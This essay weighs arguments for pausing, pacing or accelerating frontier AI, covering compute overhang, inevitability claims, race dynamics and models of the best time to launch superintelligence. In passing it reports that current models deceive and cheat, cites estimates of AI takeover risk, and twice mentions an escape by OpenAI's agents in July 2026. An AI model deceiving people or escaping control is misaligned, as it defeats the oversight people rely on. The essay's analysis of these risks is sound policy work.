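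AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* takes a position between these extremes. A jump requires the pause to end suddenly and companies to be able to catch up quickly. Governments could address the first condition by lifting a limit on training runs in steps, so that the largest run never grew more than threefold in a year. They could address the second by limiting chip production during the pause, as Plan A's joint control of new chips would let them do, so that companies had fewer spare chips when it ended. Lifting the limit in steps works only if the government stays in charge to the end, and treaties and laws don't always end on schedule. Limiting production is more reliable in this respect, because nobody can quickly build the missing factories, but it would also deprive customers of chips for harmless uses.

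Companies may not be able to catch up quickly anyway. AI Impacts notes that a very large training run probably goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size the year before. Progress in AI also brings in revenue, investment and talented staff, which help produce further progress. A company that had made no progress for two years would have less of each. Spare chips also wouldn't do much to shorten a series of experiments that have to run one after another.

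Limiting chips doesn't stop researchers from improving algorithms, however. If they continue while nobody may train a large model, the first run after the pause benefits from all of their work at once. This "algorithmic overhang" is one reason *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) recommends making companies wait before they use a new model, rather than before they train the next one. In a small example of the overhang, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay shrinks to two or three days, partly because of the work the company does in the meantime.

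The risk also depends on how long the pause lasts. The AI Futures Project worries about "dry tinder", the compute that would build up under a long international agreement and could drive a very fast intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed. A domestic slowdown of about a year would build up far less. The overhang objection is strongest against a long, total halt that could end without warning, and much weaker against a waiting period or a ceiling that rises every year. Even if AI fully caught up afterwards, a pause would delay it while the pause lasted, so the objection doesn't rule out slowing AI down. But a badly designed pause could gain less time than it seems to, and could make the period after it ends more dangerous.

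### What would people do with the time?

Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on researchers having useful work to do in the extra time. He compares studying alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can observe these failures and test ways to prevent them. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if companies used an extra year or two for this work before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wanted the public to have time to decide how to use the technology.

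Anthropic's pretraining delay gives some idea of what a company can do in a few weeks. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were. But if Lifland's estimate is about right, Anthropic did a lot of security work while delaying capabilities by a few days. The value of a slowdown depends on how a company uses its staff and chips during it, as well as on how long it delays capabilities.

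The economist Gan (2026) extends this idea in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In his model, a developer moves compute from serving customers to safety research, and does most of this research early. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as they would have otherwise, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was smaller. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how much safety a given amount of compute can produce, which nobody knows. If the main limit on safety research is a shortage of good ideas, or the need to observe models in use for months, extra compute will help less than extra time.

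The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to help with the testing. He would require companies to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before it could help build a successor. Millions of users would probably find problems that a company's own testers had missed, and governments would know what the best models could do. But the users would include criminals, and rival companies could copy the model's abilities sooner. Patel's version is a good one for models that are safe to release, but not for models like Astra, whose cyber abilities OpenAI wanted to restrict.

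### Pacing or pausing?

Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-to-90-day wait falls well short of Amodei's own target of a year or two. That is a fair criticism of the opening proposal, but the agency could lengthen the wait, and Amodei's plan for legislation includes separate rules for pacing frontier AI development.

Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how much time is enough. He doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei writes that the right choices can make it very small and rarely mentions international agreements, so Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown might be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic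 view more than he argues for it. That seems right, but the pessimistic estimate of many years is also a judgement, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

Both sides think the first year of a slowdown would be valuable. The AI Futures Project gives an example, with illustrative numbers, in which going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and careful American regulation cuts this to around 40% without letting China get ahead. Someone who accepted those numbers could consider a domestic slowdown well worth having and still find the remaining danger intolerable.

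Amodei still rejects a pause, although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers pacing, because it lets governments go faster or slower as the danger changes, while a pause risks restarting from a worse position. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that comes too early freezes AI at a stage when safety work achieves little and keeps people from learning when the dangerous stage will begin.

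That is a good argument for waiting if people can tell when they are getting close. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that they can count on being able to tell. He compares a plan to block only dangerous models to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thought. With AI research speeding up, stopping a few months too early looks less harmful than stopping a few months too late.

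Some people also worry that a pause would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this hard to believe, because if advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. The long American freeze on new nuclear reactors is a reason to take the worry a little more seriously than she does, though reactors had good substitutes and the freeze ended.

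A pause can also be conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that one leading company could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if no rival followed. In a stag hunt, the company would give up relatively little to find out whether the others are willing to cooperate. Häggström would have the company stop unconditionally, on the principle that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

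Lifland also wants a conditional pause, but one that covers the whole United States and serves as an opening to talks with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies paused, because it would have less to copy. An agreement with China could gain years, possibly decades. If the talks failed and American companies had to resume work, the United States would have gained about a year, roughly the lower end of what Amodei says he needs.

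## If AI cannot be slowed, does it follow that we should speed it up?

Even if waiting periods, compute caps and treaties would all fail, and the inevitability thesis is true, step 4 of the argument, the advice to speed AI up, still needs a reason. The Mechanize founders go straight from the thesis to the advice. In a passage that Drago quotes, they write that the "only real choice" left is between speeding up the revolution and letting someone else begin it.

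Even if AI is inevitable, that alone is not a reason to speed it up. Death is inevitable too, and few people try to hasten it. Speeding up AI makes sense only if AI is good and the effort would bring it sooner. Whether it would depends on which reading of the claim that AI cannot be slowed is true.

Under reading 4, the date is fixed, so trying to speed up AI can't bring it forward any more than trying to slow AI can delay it. An accelerationist who accepts this reading has no reason to spend money on speeding up AI.

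Reading 1 says only that superintelligence will come eventually. Hurrying might work in that case, but so might slowing down.

Under reading 2, no single actor can change the date, which means no single actor can bring it forward or delay it. If rivals would make up for a company that left, that company's extra effort probably makes no difference either. The same applies to alliances under reading 3. If the United States and China together couldn't move the date, a joint programme to speed up AI would fail as surely as a treaty to slow it down.

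Accelerationists therefore need a one-way version of the thesis, in which people can bring the date forward but can't push it back. That version is consistent, but it needs its own evidence, because the difficulty of delaying AI doesn't show that people can easily speed it up.

### The idle argument

Philosophers in the ancient world argued about a similar mistake. They called it the idle argument, or the lazy argument, and Cicero recorded it in *On Fate*. In the translation in *The Lazy Argument*, slightly shortened, it runs:

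1. If you are destined to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are destined not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your destiny.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument is named for its conclusion that effort is unnecessary, as Bailly explains in *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, his notes for a university course on Stoicism. He adds that it applies to almost any future event, so it would make all effort pointless. Opponents of the Stoics used the argument against them because the Stoics believed that fate determines everything.

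The case for acceleration applies this argument to resisting AI but not to speeding it up. If resistance is pointless because superintelligence is coming anyway, then trying to make it come faster is pointless for the same reason.

Drago points out that people who call an outcome inevitable keep recruiting for it. Marx considered the workers' revolution a law of history, yet he wrote a pamphlet to help start one. Calvin preached to convert people even though he believed God had already decided who would be saved. Drago concludes that anyone who truly believed a cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. Accelerationists could answer with an argument from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who held that fate often works through what people do. If a patient is destined to recover because he calls a doctor, the call is also part of his destiny.

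That doesn't quite follow, because Marx could have thought that the revolution would come about through pamphlets. Mechanize could likewise say that superintelligence is inevitable because enough people will choose to work on it. But then its arrival depends on those choices, including the choice of an engineer who is thinking of joining Mechanize, so it isn't coming "whatever anyone does". Mechanize can explain its recruiting this way only if it gives up reading 4.

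Cicero's account of Chrysippus also contains a mistake that is common in arguments about AI, which is to treat the timing of an inevitable event as inevitable too. It gives Socrates' death on a particular day as an example of something that will happen whatever anyone does. Socrates is certain to die, but the day depends on what he does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* point out.

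### Speeding up takes one, slowing down takes everyone

The best argument that AI can be sped up but not slowed is that whoever finishes first sets the date. One developer can bring the date forward by working faster, but delaying it requires everyone who would have finished at about the same time to slow down.

Suppose company A would build superintelligence in January 2030, B in July 2030 and C in January 2031. If A stops, the first superintelligence arrives only six months later, because B builds it instead. If A works faster, the date comes forward by however much time A saves. C can't delay the date by stopping, and can bring it forward only by overtaking A.

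So the leader has more power to hasten AI than to delay it, but a company well behind has little power to do either. One company's decision can also change the speed of all the others. Drago traces the current investment boom to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which most people at the company didn't expect to succeed. This supports the accelerationists' claim that one actor can speed up AI. It also suggests that one actor can choose not to, which has a similar effect on when AI arrives as slowing it down. Grace counts this as a way to slow AI, and notes that a laboratory can also slow its rivals by publishing less research that helps them.

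Besides, being able to speed AI up isn't a reason to do it. If one developer can commit everyone to a faster pace, while holding back requires all of them, each has a reason to be careful. Suppose that speeding up would be a mistake, and that ten developers each decide independently whether to do it, with a 10% chance of judging wrongly. The chance that at least one of them speeds up is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer in this position should want more agreement from others before it acts.

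### If others will build it anyway

Many people who work on AI give a more personal reason. They say that if their rivals will build AI anyway, staying out won't delay it, and they will lose their influence over how safe it is and what people use it for.

If AI can't be slowed, that can be a good reason to take part in developing it, but it isn't a reason to speed it up. If AI would arrive just as soon without a company, the company gains only influence by taking part, and it can use that influence to push for slower development. Amodei's call for pacing got so much attention largely because he runs one of the leading companies.

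In practice, a new company probably does speed up AI development somewhat. In *Pause AI / Veganish*, a forum commenter suggests that Anthropic may have enlarged the AI industry more than it has displaced worse competitors. It has attracted investment, created demand for language models and increased the number of people who know how to build them. The commenter gives no measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. When investors are willing to fund several loss-making companies at once, a new one doesn't have to displace another. If it adds ten units of research effort and its rivals cut theirs by four, the total still rises by six, and AI develops faster. The claim that "others will do it anyway" would be strictly true only if the rivals cut theirs by ten.

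The belief that AI cannot be slowed can also make itself true. Suppose ten companies are in a stag hunt, where each would prefer to slow down if the others did too. If each expects the others to carry on, all ten will carry on, and each can point to the other nine as proof that it was right. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that pessimism about a rival country can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

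Leaving the race can achieve something too. Carlsmith notes that a company dropping out can spend more of its resources on safety research that everyone can use, and may slightly reduce the pressure on the other companies. He adds that a company might refuse on moral grounds to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it. Drago compares blaming the incentives to saying "I was just following orders". These moral arguments won't persuade someone who cares only about consequences, but that person still has to show that joining the race has better consequences than leaving it.

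### Who should arrive first?

Other accelerationists care more about who builds superintelligence first than about when it arrives. If it is coming, they would rather a careful company or a democratic country built it. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He says Anthropic has looked for a middle way by trying to make AI companies compete on safety.

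Whether to rush depends on what the rival will do. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if a rival country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush whatever you do, you should rush too, because this lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves your side in charge if things go well. But if the rival would have held back, your rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. The case for rushing therefore depends on a confident prediction that the rival will rush. It also depends on your being the safer of the two, and developers are poor judges of whether they are.

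The hope that someone careful will win the AI race has probably drawn more competitors into it. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build a superintelligent AI himself. Grace observed in 2022 that many people from the AI safety community had gone into building more capable AI, and that some were running the companies that build it.

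Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that a careful company can stay careful. He writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". "Cannot" is too strong, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its 14-day wait and its delayed training run, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. But those measures were small, and Amodei was also proposing a law that would make his rivals wait. A delay long enough to lose the lead would be a much harder test of whether a company's caution can survive its self-interest.

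Even if everyone agreed on who the careful developer was, that developer would still have to decide how fast to go. If it had a lead, it could slow down to make its AI safer without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". An accelerationist could therefore recommend going fast now to build a lead and slowing down later.

Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are both 24 months from superintelligence. The careful company speeds up so that it could finish in 18 months, and plans to spend the last six on safety. What happens next depends on how much of the gain its rival copies:

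| How much of the gain the rival copies | When the rival finishes | Time the careful company has for safety at the end | Time everyone else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | 6 months | None |
| Half | Month 21 | 3 months | 3 months |
| All | Month 18 | None | 6 months |

If the rival copies nothing, the plan works and superintelligence arrives no earlier than it would have otherwise. If the rival copies everything, the careful company gains nothing, and governments and outside researchers have six months less to prepare. If it copies half, the plan could still be worthwhile, because three months of safety work on the most advanced models may be worth more than three months on today's. But the plan is riskier than it sounds, because AI companies copy each other a great deal, and a rival may also respond by raising more money or taking fewer precautions.

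For a developer that is already ahead, wanting to arrive first justifies only enough speed to stay ahead. Going any faster needs another reason. The same logic underlies Lifland's fallback if talks with China fail, which is to go "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

It may even be better to lose the race. In one of Grace's models, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely than you to use the technology badly. If you race too, you have a 50% chance of winning. If you put everything into safety, you are certain to lose, but your work gets the rival halfway to full safety. The model favors putting everything into safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, and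 different numbers could make racing the better choice. The result also depends heavily on the rival using your safety work, which a reckless rival might not do.

### Other responses to inevitability

Preparation makes sense even under reading 4. People who can't delay a hurricane board up their windows, but they don't wish for it to arrive sooner. Drago reports that Matthew Barnett of Mechanize has himself guessed there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Mechanize expects people to live on government support, investments or charity instead. If so, governments should arrange the support before wages fall, and they would have more time to do that if automation came later.

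Even reading 4 is compatible with differential technological development, because even if the date of superintelligence is fixed, the dates of the technologies that might protect people from it need not be. The strict determinism of the Mechanize founders would rule this out, but Drago replies that nothing forces tools for cyberattack to come before tools for cyberdefence. He also cites the Apollo programme, in which the American government paid for technology that might otherwise have taken decades longer and gave makers of integrated circuits an early market.

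Drago wants more investment in powerful AI systems with narrow uses, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also wants AI that works for one person and uses what that person knows, and his company is building this kind of AI. He thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters because people can pay for tools that keep them employable only while they still have wages. He says Mechanize is also trying to change the order, by hurrying full automation ahead of tools that help workers.

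It isn't easy to speed up only the good technologies. A system that finds software flaws for its owners to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. Drago would also spread AI models and computing power more widely, which might stop a few companies from controlling them but would make compute governance harder. Carlsmith thinks AI with less autonomy or generality could provide many of the benefits of more dangerous systems, but he expects that relying on it would mean giving up more than supporters of this approach hope.

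Slowing at the margin means accepting that AI will come and still trying to gain a few weeks or months where possible. This fits reading 1 well. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference to safety. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that he expects and hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until companies have safety standards in common (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

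### The accelerationist case for going slower

Someone who wants advanced AI as soon as possible might also have reason to support pacing. The writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* in his newsletter on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei first called for pacing, and the technology publisher O'Reilly later carried the essay. Rao (2026) sums up his thesis as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a popular military training saying, "slow is smooth and smooth is fast", which means that people who rush lose more time to mistakes than they save.

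One such mistake could be an accident that turns the public against AI. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* argues that accelerationists should accept some caution now, because a catastrophe could slow AI for decades, much as Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. If pacing delays advanced AI by one year and a backlash would delay it by twenty, pacing brings advanced AI sooner on average as long as it cuts the chance of a backlash by more than five percentage points.

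Nuclear power is a less convincing example of an accident halting a technology than it seems. Italians voted against it the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its reactors, but the American freeze on new reactors began eight years before the accident. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 hasn't caused a lasting freeze on AI, though an accident that killed people might have a much bigger effect.

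Some people who are enthusiastic about technology in general also favor caution. The Roots of Progress, which promotes a philosophy of progress, sees safety as something that engineers and good governance achieve. It rejects a "pedal to the metal" approach, partly because it thinks the public would never accept one.

Accelerationists who fear a backlash can't easily also hold the inevitability thesis. If a frightened public could hold AI back for decades, a feasible coalition can change the date, and reading 3 is false. Accelerationists who fight regulation because it would delay AI have the same problem, since they assume that laws can slow it.

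## Are the benefits of arriving sooner worth the risk?

Some accelerationists think people could slow AI down, but that doing so would be a terrible mistake because patients would die waiting for cures. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder" (reported in Fortune, 2023).

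Delaying a life-saving technology means that some people die who could have been saved, even if nobody can name them. But "murder" is the wrong word for this. A scientist who retires early may delay a cure by years, and nobody calls that murder. If such a delay were murder, launching an AI with a real chance of killing everyone would have to count as something worse.

404 Media complained that the manifesto attacks a straw man, since most people like technology. Amodei, for example, wants to slow AI down but also believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In August 2025 the entrepreneur John Collison asked him, in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, whether slowing AI too much was the big risk. Amodei answered that he would accept economic growth of 9% a year instead of 10% as insurance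 against the dangers. At 9%, an economy takes about eleven years to grow as much as it would in ten years at 10%.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize argues for speed more carefully than Andreessen does. He favours it mainly for what AI could do for the billions of people alive today, through faster medical progress and greater wealth. He relies on these near-term gains because he thinks no one can predict any others. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so he gives little weight to claims about the next billion years. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

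### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, so the delay saves as many lives as it loses if it cuts the risk by about 0.7 points (60/82). If superintelligence would prevent only half the deaths, the break-even point is about 0.4 points.

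Both of Barnett's judgements fit this calculation. A one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points would be well worth it, while a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about seven points to be worthwhile. Gould and Bostock studied a 60-day waiting period, which they expect to delay superintelligence by 126 days. That would have to cut the risk by about a quarter of a point.

The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

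| What superintelligence would do | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.73 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| Have a 50% chance of preventing half of all deaths | 0.18 points |
| Prevent every death, but only ten years after it arrives, with later lives discounted at 3% a year | 0.54 points |
| Prevent every death, but give each person it saves only 10 more years | 0.18 points |
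| Prevent every death and make everyone's life twice as good | 2.0 points |

The last two rows measure years of life instead of lives, assuming that the average person has 40 years left. Most people who die in a given year are old, so if medicine saved them without stopping ageing, each would gain far fewer years than the average person would lose in an extinction. If superintelligence also stopped ageing, this correction would be unnecessary, because an 80-year-old would have as long to live as a child.

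If life became twice as good, a year's delay would also mean that every living person lost a year of the improvement, which is worth one ordinary year. In an extinction, each person would lose 40 years of double quality, or 80 ordinary years. The ratio is one eightieth, which adds 1.25 points to the 0.73. If people went on to live for a thousand years, though, one year of waiting would hardly matter to anyone who survived it.

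Even if slow hospitals and drug trials mean that cures take ten years to reach patients, delaying superintelligence by a year still delays each cure by a year. The slow rollout makes that delay less harmful only if people give less weight to later lives, or if ordinary medicine finds some of the cures in the meantime. Existing AI could help find them, even during a slowdown.

### How much risk would the delay remove?

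People who agree on the harm of a year's delay can still disagree about whether to wait, because their estimates of the risk differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Barnett thinks the risk is very low. If the risk were only 0.5% and superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay would not be worth it even if it removed the risk entirely. But in the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, careful regulation cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. If a takeover killed everyone, that reduction would be worth more than 40 years of delay.

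The value of a delay depends on how much of the risk it would remove, not just on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely and that safety research is hopeless has a reason never to launch, but no reason to wait a year and then launch. Barnett doubts that delay would help much. He points out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, and sees no evidence that its good behaviour is a pretence.

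That is a good argument against keeping AI in the laboratory for decades. It is weaker against pacing, because millions of people would still be using current models and finding their faults. Learning from accidents also requires surviving them. Engineers can study a crashed plane and build a better one, but nobody would be left to study an AI that had killed everyone. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is also evidence that AI that behaves well with ordinary users may not behave well elsewhere.

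### People who don't exist yet

The calculations so far count only people alive now. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, showed how much changes if future people count equally. He began with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

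Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If only existing people count, and superintelligence would prevent every death, the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of about sixteen months.

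Barnett replies that Bostrom's argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and could settle the galaxies themselves. Human extinction would then be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the far future would not be empty.

The value of an AI civilisation would depend on what the AI systems were like. They might not be conscious, or might fill the galaxies with things nobody would value. Barnett thinks that sophisticated AI systems could matter morally as much as people do, and he may be right. But his reply works only if it is nearly certain that an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one. If there is a 50% chance that it would be as good and a 50% chance that it would be worthless, reducing the risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 5 million years.

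Barnett's better reply is that a delay has to change the far future permanently. If AI systems will replace people sooner or later whatever anyone does, a slowdown only postpones this, and over billions of years the postponement hardly matters. This is a fair demand, and a delay would meet it if it gave researchers time to work out how to control superintelligence, but not if it only postponed AI.

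*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other projects can do as much good as reducing existential risk, even if we give future generations enormous weight. That makes Bostrom's rule of minimising existential risk too simple, but it isn't an argument for speeding up AI.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom noted in a 2003 essay that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people have to live long enough to benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) develops this argument in detail. Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

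In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, a launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

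This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later. Bostrom therefore lets safety research cut the remaining risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying. If p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

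If this comes out below zero, it is best to launch at once. Some of his results are:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
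| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor almost useless. Discounting later years of life at 3% a year lengthens some waits, because people then care less about living for centuries. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

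These results depend heavily on a death rate that is too high. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which follows from a life expectancy of 40 years if people are equally likely to die at any age. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are in little danger of dying in the next few years, so waiting does much less harm than the model assumes.

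In the case with a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate in the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months, and a risk at launch of about 6% instead of 19%. Eleven years is a slight overestimate, because the people waiting would grow older and die at a rising rate. At a 5% starting risk, launching at once would still be best.

One of Bostrom's arguments for speed comes from a more elaborate model. He assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can probably learn much more with the system to study. Suppose the system is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by only 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, and at 25% a year for the year after that. At the normal pace, the best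 plan is to pause for nine months after the system is built and launch with a risk of about 9%. If people could have the system today, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 10%.

Hurrying would therefore bring the launch forward by four and a half years and add about one percentage point of risk. In the simple calculation, launching that much sooner is worth about three points of added risk to existing people, so they should favor hurrying. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

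The case for hurrying depends on the pause happening. If competition forced a company to launch the system as soon as it was built, hurrying would leave the whole 20% risk in place. Bostrom himself notes that nobody can currently tell who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Anyone who doubts that companies or governments would stop at the last moment has a good reason not to rush.

A treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would also change the answer. Bostrom accepts that even the prospect of one could justify waiting for decades, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a serious omission if Amodei is right about cures in the next five to ten years, since some could come from AI well short of superintelligence. Barnett is sceptical of relying on specialised medical AI. He notes that more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners,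 which also needed industrial infrastructure such as large liquid helium plants. He expects the greatest benefits to come from general-purpose agents that can do all the supporting work too, and accepts that the same abilities make them dangerous.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's results come mostly from longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones found that the case for taking risks would be much weaker if AI mainly made people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year.

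If running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything, it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying, so at some point they should stop running it.

When they should stop depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them. At γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter, and at γ = 3 to an eighth. At γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

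If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, people should never switch it on, even at γ = 1. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and moving from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of growth to none, so the model can't be much of a guide to what governments should do. It is more useful for showing which kinds of benefit could justify a large risk.

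Jones also asks what single risk of extinction people should accept in return for different benefits:

| | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle column shows a singularity in the mathematical sense. At γ = 2 it justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction, because no amount of wealth can raise a person's well-being above a fixed ceiling. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. The case for accelerating AI is therefore much weaker when it rests mostly on economic growth than when it rests on curing disease.

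These limits apply only to the choice between launching and never launching, so they don't show whether launching now is better than launching next year. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

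### Who gains, and who takes the risk?

The best date to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want it sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Jones finds something similar for people on low incomes, who gain more from extra consumption. Someone with cancer may not survive a five-year delay that a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country could easily wait out. Bostrom worries that a pause might never end if the people who control it are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

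But everyone would face the risk of extinction, including people who might never receive the treatments. Bostrom's main models assume that everyone would live longer. If only half of people did, the other half would be risking their lives for other people's benefit. If the treatments were expensive, poor people would have much less reason to want an early launch. The models also treat death as the worst outcome, although a few people who controlled a superintelligence could make life worse than death for the rest.

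Another problem is that these calculations rely on averages. Bostrom says his probability of doom can also mean the share of the population that dies. The calculation that justifies almost a 97% chance of extinction would therefore also justify killing almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would agree to. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad. He notes that many people would disagree, and if extinction is worse, the acceptable risk is lower.

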